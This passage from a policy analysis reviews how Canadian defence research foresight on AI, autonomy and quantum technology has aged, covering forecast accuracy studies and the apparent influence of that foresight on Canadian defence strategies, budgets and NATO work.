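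Araya agrees with Priems and Gizewski that slow procurement and poor data sharing hold Canada back. Both name several of the same uses of AI and autonomy, such as swarms, virtual assistants and autonomous convoys. Priems and Gizewski took some of these from a 2019 DRDC paper by Alain Auger, and DRDC helped organize the workshops, so the agreement may partly reflect DRDC's earlier work. But Araya worries more about Canada falling behind, while Priems and Gizewski worry more about trusting machines too soon.

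### How the judgements have aged

The uses listed on the deep learning card were fairly safe predictions, since US defence agencies were already funding research on target recognition and video analysis. The card also includes what people at leading AI companies expected, including progress in unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data. That was a good prediction, because large language models, which produce text and computer code, learn mostly from unlabelled text.

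The card doesn't mention these models, which is unsurprising because it dates from April 2017, two months before Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind them. DRDC and the National Research Council issued the card in 2023 without updating it, although ChatGPT was already public, so the omission reflects their publishing more than the analysts' foresight.

In 2022, Priems and Gizewski described AI as confined to discrete functions and specific tasks. Araya described the AI of the time similarly but expected later generations to go beyond that limit. Araya's was the better judgement, as the same general-purpose models now write software and help with research.

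The card's wording on self-improvement has aged worst. Among public fears about AI, it lists economic disruption, job losses and "science-fiction based fears" that machines will become able to upgrade themselves without human oversight. The card was describing public opinion and made no forecast, but a planner could easily have taken its choice of the phrase "science-fiction based" as a reason to ignore the subject.

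METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful comparison. METR evaluates AI systems, and the AI company Anthropic gave it access to internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

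The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR found that AI was helping human researchers to build better AI, not that machines were upgrading themselves without human oversight. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, but that is Mowshowitz's own extrapolation.

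Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by July 2026, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### How accurate are long-range military forecasts?

The trend cards contain too few dated forecasts to score DRDC's accuracy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory tested a larger set from the United States. They took 81 statements about ground warfare technology in about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel.

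Ten senior army scientists judged the statements, with at least four assessing each one. A forecast was entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit, and where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a single score, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable assessors. They measured accuracy in three ways:

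| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true) | 0.76 |
| Forecasts at least half true | 66 of 81 (81%) |
| Forecasts that pointed to a promising line of research | 72 of 81 (89%) |

Forecasts about information technology, which included sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87. Those about physical technology, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeats the overall result as "76% or better" and recommends such forecasts to NATO's research managers.

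This is less encouraging for AI, an information technology, than it might seem. Several of the forecasts concerned autonomy, and most of the assessors thought that the ones about unmanned tanks and robotic scouts had come true, but the test was lenient. A single working system anywhere in the world was enough, whereas DRDC forecast in 2002 that robots or remotely controlled platforms would be prevalent on the battlefield. Some of the 81 statements were also very easy, such as the one that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield.

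The measured success rate of forecasts depends heavily on the test used. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues (2013) that counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close to the predicted date. Only 14% of forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead met that test.

Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that the forecasters missed, and they call this omission a profound limitation. A forecaster who described drones and sensors correctly but did not foresee large language models would lose no points. For a defence department that wants to avoid surprise, such a miss could matter more than a wrong prediction.

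It is also unclear why forecasts about information technology did better. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier suggestion that forecasters could extend the trend because computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper. If that is the reason, an acceleration like the one at Anthropic would make AI harder to forecast. A planner who extended the trend from 2024 and 2025 would have expected about half the progress METR estimated.

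## What Canadian defence plans and NATO took from the assessments

DRDC intends its assessments to inform decisions, the fourth stage of its framework. The clearest sign of success would be a defence plan that cites one of its foresight reports. A plan might also list DRDC staff as authors, and they could have brought in ideas from the foresight work. Often a plan only agrees with DRDC, which is weak evidence of influence because Canada's allies were reaching similar conclusions about AI and quantum technology at the same time.

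### The quantum strategy

The records are most complete for quantum technology, which covers sensors, computers and communication systems that work by controlling delicate quantum states of light and matter. DRDC was already assessing quantum computing and encryption in 2004, and quantum science was one of the seven technologies in its 2010 disruption game.

The Department of National Defence's *DND/CAF Quantum S&T Strategy* followed in January 2021. Desmartis (2021), who headed DRDC at the time, signed its *Foreword*. The strategy aims to turn quantum research into equipment, build partnerships, and coordinate the department's spending.

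The department chose to start with sensors. Quantum systems are easy to disturb, which makes them good at detecting very faint magnetic fields, vibrations or changes in gravity. Possible products include radar that detects stealth aircraft, gravity sensors that find tunnels, and navigation equipment that works without GPS. The department thought such sensors could affect defence within five years. Canada was already strong in the field and had a huge territory to watch, particularly in the Arctic. The department also doubted that anyone would develop sensors tough enough for military use in time unless it got involved early.

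In the strategy, the department promises to use "partner organization technology road mapping and foresight", which means foresight by other organisations. None of the seven items in the reference list is a DRDC foresight report, though one is a general DRDC publication from 2013, cited in a passage on international standards. The strategy also cites a long-range forecast, but it is an economic one from a 2017 National Research Council study, which projected that the quantum industry would contribute between 1.7% and 3.4% of Canada's GDP by 2040. DRDC's leadership clearly supported the strategy, but readers can't tell whether DRDC's foresight programme contributed to it.

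### From strategy to prototypes

In February 2021, a month after the strategy came out, the Institut quantique at the Université de Sherbrooke began work on a report for DRDC and the National Research Council. It finished the *Quantum Computing Research Roadmap for Canadian Defence Challenges* in March 2022. In interviews, key people at DRDC and in the armed forces identified computing problems their organisations faced, and Canadian companies presented their technology. The report ends with a proposed plan for bringing quantum computing into Canadian defence. This process resembles the collate and assess stages of DRDC's framework, so the roadmap is a good candidate for a study that shaped later decisions.

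The next plan was the Department of National Defence's *Quantum 2030*. The department released it in early April 2023, as IoT World Today reported in *Canadian Armed Forces Releases Quantum Strategy* (2023). It gives DRDC four "missions":

| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-enhanced radar | Build and field-test a long-range prototype | Detecting stealth aircraft without being noticed |
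| Quantum-enhanced lidar, which works like radar but with laser light | Build and field-test a prototype | Seeing under water and through fog, smoke or nets |
| Quantum algorithms | Solve a defence or security problem better than an ordinary computer can | Logistics and other hard calculations |
| Quantum networking | Link several defence sites over long distances, with partners | Secure messages and calls; connecting quantum sensors and computers |

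The general target is level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means a prototype ready for demonstration in realistic operating conditions. The department therefore isn't promising equipment that troops can use by 2030.

The department chose areas where Canada and DRDC were already strong, where the work would complement that of allies, and where success was likely. It also considered whether some of the work was too sensitive to give to outsiders, and how relevant each technology would be to future operations. Foresight is meant to help judge that relevance, but the department doesn't say what evidence it used.

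The networking mission is an example of studying a technology before it is worth buying. One use of such a network is quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys. According to the department, experts do not yet recommend it for national security systems because it still has serious technical problems, which the department treats as a reason to do research. A working network would also let DRDC study the weaknesses of similar networks in other countries.

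DRDC reissued the plan in April 2024 and named three authors, Salvail, Obas Compton and Whittaker (2024), all from its science policy directorate. This is the firmest evidence that DRDC staff shaped a Canadian defence plan. But the plan cites neither the Sherbrooke roadmap nor any DRDC foresight report. Because DRDC commissioned the roadmap and wrote the plan, the authors probably knew about the roadmap, which may have influenced the mission on algorithms.

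The department chose the missions before it did detailed feasibility studies, and those studies could lead it to revise the missions. Field tests are due between April 2027 and March 2030. The department promised a progress report for the end of the plan's fourth year, March 2027, and a final report on the lessons learned. If it publishes the reports, outsiders will be able to compare the plan with its results.

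### Money for quantum research

Some of the money comes from funding to modernise NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that defends North American airspace. *Continental Defence S&T Initiatives* (Komal, 2025), a briefing by the head of DRDC, lists $71 million for quantum technology.

The briefing's emphasis differs slightly from that of *Quantum 2030*. According to Komal, navigation is the quantum technology closest to readiness, and DRDC expects to see it in ships and aircraft that must operate without GPS. Navigation isn't one of the four missions, although DRDC supported research on it through other programmes. Komal writes that the routes to practical use for quantum technology in general are still "to be determined".

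DRDC's two new quantum laboratories fit both plans. DRDC reports that one works on radar, navigation and communications that are hard to intercept. The other studies optical and infrared sensing and is secure enough for work classified as secret.

Canada's interest in quantum technology also has other explanations. The federal government committed $360 million over seven years to a national quantum strategy in its 2021 budget, and the department's own strategy cites large programmes in the United States, Britain, Germany and China. The Quantum Insider's *Canada's Defence Strategy Lists Quantum Among High-Value Sectors* (2026) reported that the new Defence Industrial Strategy treats quantum as a sector that Canada should control itself. DRDC's early interest may have helped the department respond, but it would have had good reasons to invest anyway.

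### DRDC's part in the AI strategy

The department announced its first AI strategy on 7 March 2024 in a *DM/CDS Message* (2024) to staff. In the strategy, the Department of National Defence (2024) commits to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. The document lists the quantum strategy among the policies it follows but doesn't cite a DRDC foresight report.

DRDC's laboratory work does appear as a case study. In 2018, the navy asked DRDC's operational research centre whether data from its ships could predict breakdowns. The centre took three years of sensor readings from four systems, including diesel engines and gearboxes. It sorted the readings into normal periods and periods before a failure, checked the failures against maintenance records, and trained neural networks to spot unusual patterns. In early results, the networks predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75% of the time. They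 also raised false alarms, but the department doesn't say how many, so it is hard to judge how useful the warnings would be.

In the same year, DRDC received the study it had commissioned of scientific papers on intelligent maintenance. The department's account of the ship project begins with a request from the navy rather than with that study.

The strategy's main proposal is a defence AI centre, which would test AI systems and help the rest of the department adopt them. The department cites as models the centres that the United States and Australia set up in 2018 and Britain set up in 2022. DRDC's research centres would be among the new centre's partners. Another part of the department, the Digital Transformation Office, was assigned to write the implementation plan.

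DRDC had some involvement in the strategy before its release. In *When the Teeth Eat the Tail*, an independent study of AI in Canadian defence, Engen (2023) thanks a DRDC official for supplying a draft of it and DRDC for permission to cite that draft. DRDC may not have written the draft itself.

The DRDC-funded workshops may not have led to the strategy. Araya's 2022 report on them recommended one, but the draft strategy dates from the same year, so the department may well have been working on it already.

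Other points of agreement are just as hard to interpret. The department requires a human "in the loop" wherever AI is involved in lethal force, much as Priems and Gizewski had advised the army. But Engen found a similar commitment in every part of the Canadian military that had taken a position on AI, so the department could have taken it from any of them. Like Priems and Gizewski, the strategy also describes even the most advanced AI as limited to specific tasks, and it leaves general AI out of its scope.

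Engen doubts that the department lacks good advice. In Engen's view, the armed forces had already done much of the thinking about AI, but their branches keep separate data and computer systems and rarely work together. Procurement is another obstacle. Engen cites a study that found the department's information technology projects took 9.6 years on average between 2011 and 2015. At that rate, a project that began when the AI strategy came out would finish in late 2033, more than three years after the strategy's deadline.

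### Money for autonomous systems

The NORAD briefing gives a better idea of what DRDC is actually paying for. Komal describes twelve research initiatives and gives approved amounts for most of them. These are the five largest:

| Initiative | Approved |
|---|---|
| Combining sensors and weapons across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace | $225 million |
| Arctic research | $161 million |
| Semi-autonomous systems | $112 million |
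| Defence against drones | $77 million |
| Quantum technology | $71 million |

The $112 million is for uncrewed vehicles that can keep working when conditions change quickly or communications fail. Researchers will work on aircraft, ships and land vehicles, and on ways for one person to manage several machines. In the near term, DRDC hopes to put uncrewed vehicles on the navy's new River-class ships or its Arctic patrol ships, and to use others for resupply, clearing minefields and evacuating the wounded. Later it wants to advise on what future helicopters and submarines will need.

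Other initiatives also include AI spending. The largest has a strand called "algorithmic warfare", and a $23 million cyber initiative includes automation, so total AI spending can't be calculated from the briefing.

Priems and Gizewski had suggested several of the same uses for autonomous vehicles. But on the slide about semi-autonomous systems, Komal names only lessons from the war in Ukraine as an influence on the work, including the roles in air assault and in supplying troops under attack. Foresight may still have prepared DRDC's scientists to recognise those lessons.

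The overall budget has changed little since then. In its 2026 fact sheet, DRDC put NORAD research at $4.23 billion over 20 years, including $1.28 billion for the four years to March 2028. The four-year amount averages about $320 million a year, close to the total annual budget given on DRDC's profile page, although it is unclear how much the two figures overlap. DRDC has begun to choose research areas for the second phase. It also leads the early work on BOREALIS, a federal initiative to speed up the development of defence technology.

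DRDC's recent reports on AI are mostly about tools. The Department of National Defence's *The future is now at DRDC* (2026) dates DRDC's work on AI to 2000. Its examples include software that blacks out sensitive passages in documents before their release, and research on tracking ships and distinguishing concussion from post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2025, DRDC tried an AI system that screens video from aircraft. In an exercise, DRDC used another tool to find disinformation in more than 24,000 invented social media messages.

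Similar ideas appear in the deep learning trend card and the 2010 game, but DRDC doesn't connect the tools to either one.

In 2025, DRDC staff took part in long-term planning and produced a set of documents to help the armed forces decide what to invest in, looking as far ahead as 2040. Foresight ought to matter in this kind of work, but DRDC's short description of the planning doesn't mention any.

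### What evaluators found

Plans can leave out their sources for reasons such as brevity or secrecy, but evaluators inside the Department of National Defence can see more. The department's *Evaluation of the Defence Science and Technology Program* (2015) covers DRDC's work from 2008 to 2014. It examined the S&T Functional Assessment, whose findings fed into DRDC's guidance for the next planning cycle, and found "no documented evidence" of how senior managers had made the related decisions.

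That finding concerns research management in general rather than foresight specifically, but it shows that DRDC's advice could affect a decision without leaving a record. The lack of citations in later plans therefore doesn't prove that planners ignored the advice. The evaluators also couldn't establish how far managers had followed the recommendations of outside reviews of DRDC's work. They were more positive about the value of the work, and listed identifying future military needs among DRDC's important contributions.

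A later evaluation, the Department of National Defence's *Evaluation of the All Domain Situational Awareness Program* (2021), traced influence much more successfully. The programme funded research on watching Canada's northern approaches and had an initial budget of $133 million over five years. The department's policy branch called it a foundation of NORAD modernisation, and the evaluators concluded that it had informed the 2021 federal budget. Of the survey respondents, 71% agreed that the programme was helping enough with plans for future defence science.

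The programme's funding arrived so suddenly that projects began without proper plans, and DRDC's research planning didn't always match the military's priorities. Still, the evaluators could name the advice, the people who received it and a decision it informed. Nobody has published a similar account for DRDC's technology foresight. The surveillance programme probably had an easier task, since it was offering solutions to a problem the government already wanted to solve.

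IDEaS, the Department of National Defence's programme for funding outside inventors, has $1.6 billion over 20 years. Engen reports that roughly two-thirds of the proposals it receives involve AI. The department's *Evaluation of the IDEaS Program* found that the programme needed better strategic direction. Foresight could help provide that by suggesting which problems to put to inventors.

The department also tried to measure the reach of defence science by the share of its initiatives and projects that such science supports. The target was at least 90% by March 2024. The Department of National Defence's *Core responsibility 4* shows a result of 50.78% for 2021–22 and none for the following two years. The measure covers all scientific support, from crack repairs to long-range forecasts, so even a good result would not have shown the reach of the forecasts alone.

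### Ideas that came from NATO

DRDC has long taken part in NATO research. In a plan from about 2004, DRDC (then called Defence R&D Canada) wrote that it was contributing to the alliance's transformation through NATO's research organisation. More recently, it has joined NATO's Quantum Group, which connects the department with quantum companies in other member countries.

The citations, however, show Canada drawing on NATO's work. In their 2023 account of DRDC's method, Auger and colleagues use two NATO foresight documents. The first, from 2017, states that autonomous technology and AI are increasingly available and that private companies dominate their development. It also warns that these companies' intellectual property rights could prevent governments from adapting the technology for defence. The second, from 2018, looks to 2035 and beyond, and identifies AI, autonomy and human enhancement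 as sources of new legal and ethical questions. NATO uses it to guide defence planning, including targets for what allied forces should be able to do.

DRDC borrowed ideas from NATO and adapted its disruption game from a NATO one. The Canadian AI strategy cites NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI as a standard to adopt.

DRDC's scientists may have contributed to some of the NATO work that DRDC later used. If so, agreement between DRDC and NATO would be weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people could have supplied both opinions.

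DRDC reports that NATO has recognised its new sizing system for body armour, which could raise the share of Canadian personnel whose plates fit from about 3% to as much as 96%. None of these documents shows as direct a link between NATO and DRDC's assessments of AI, autonomy or quantum technology.
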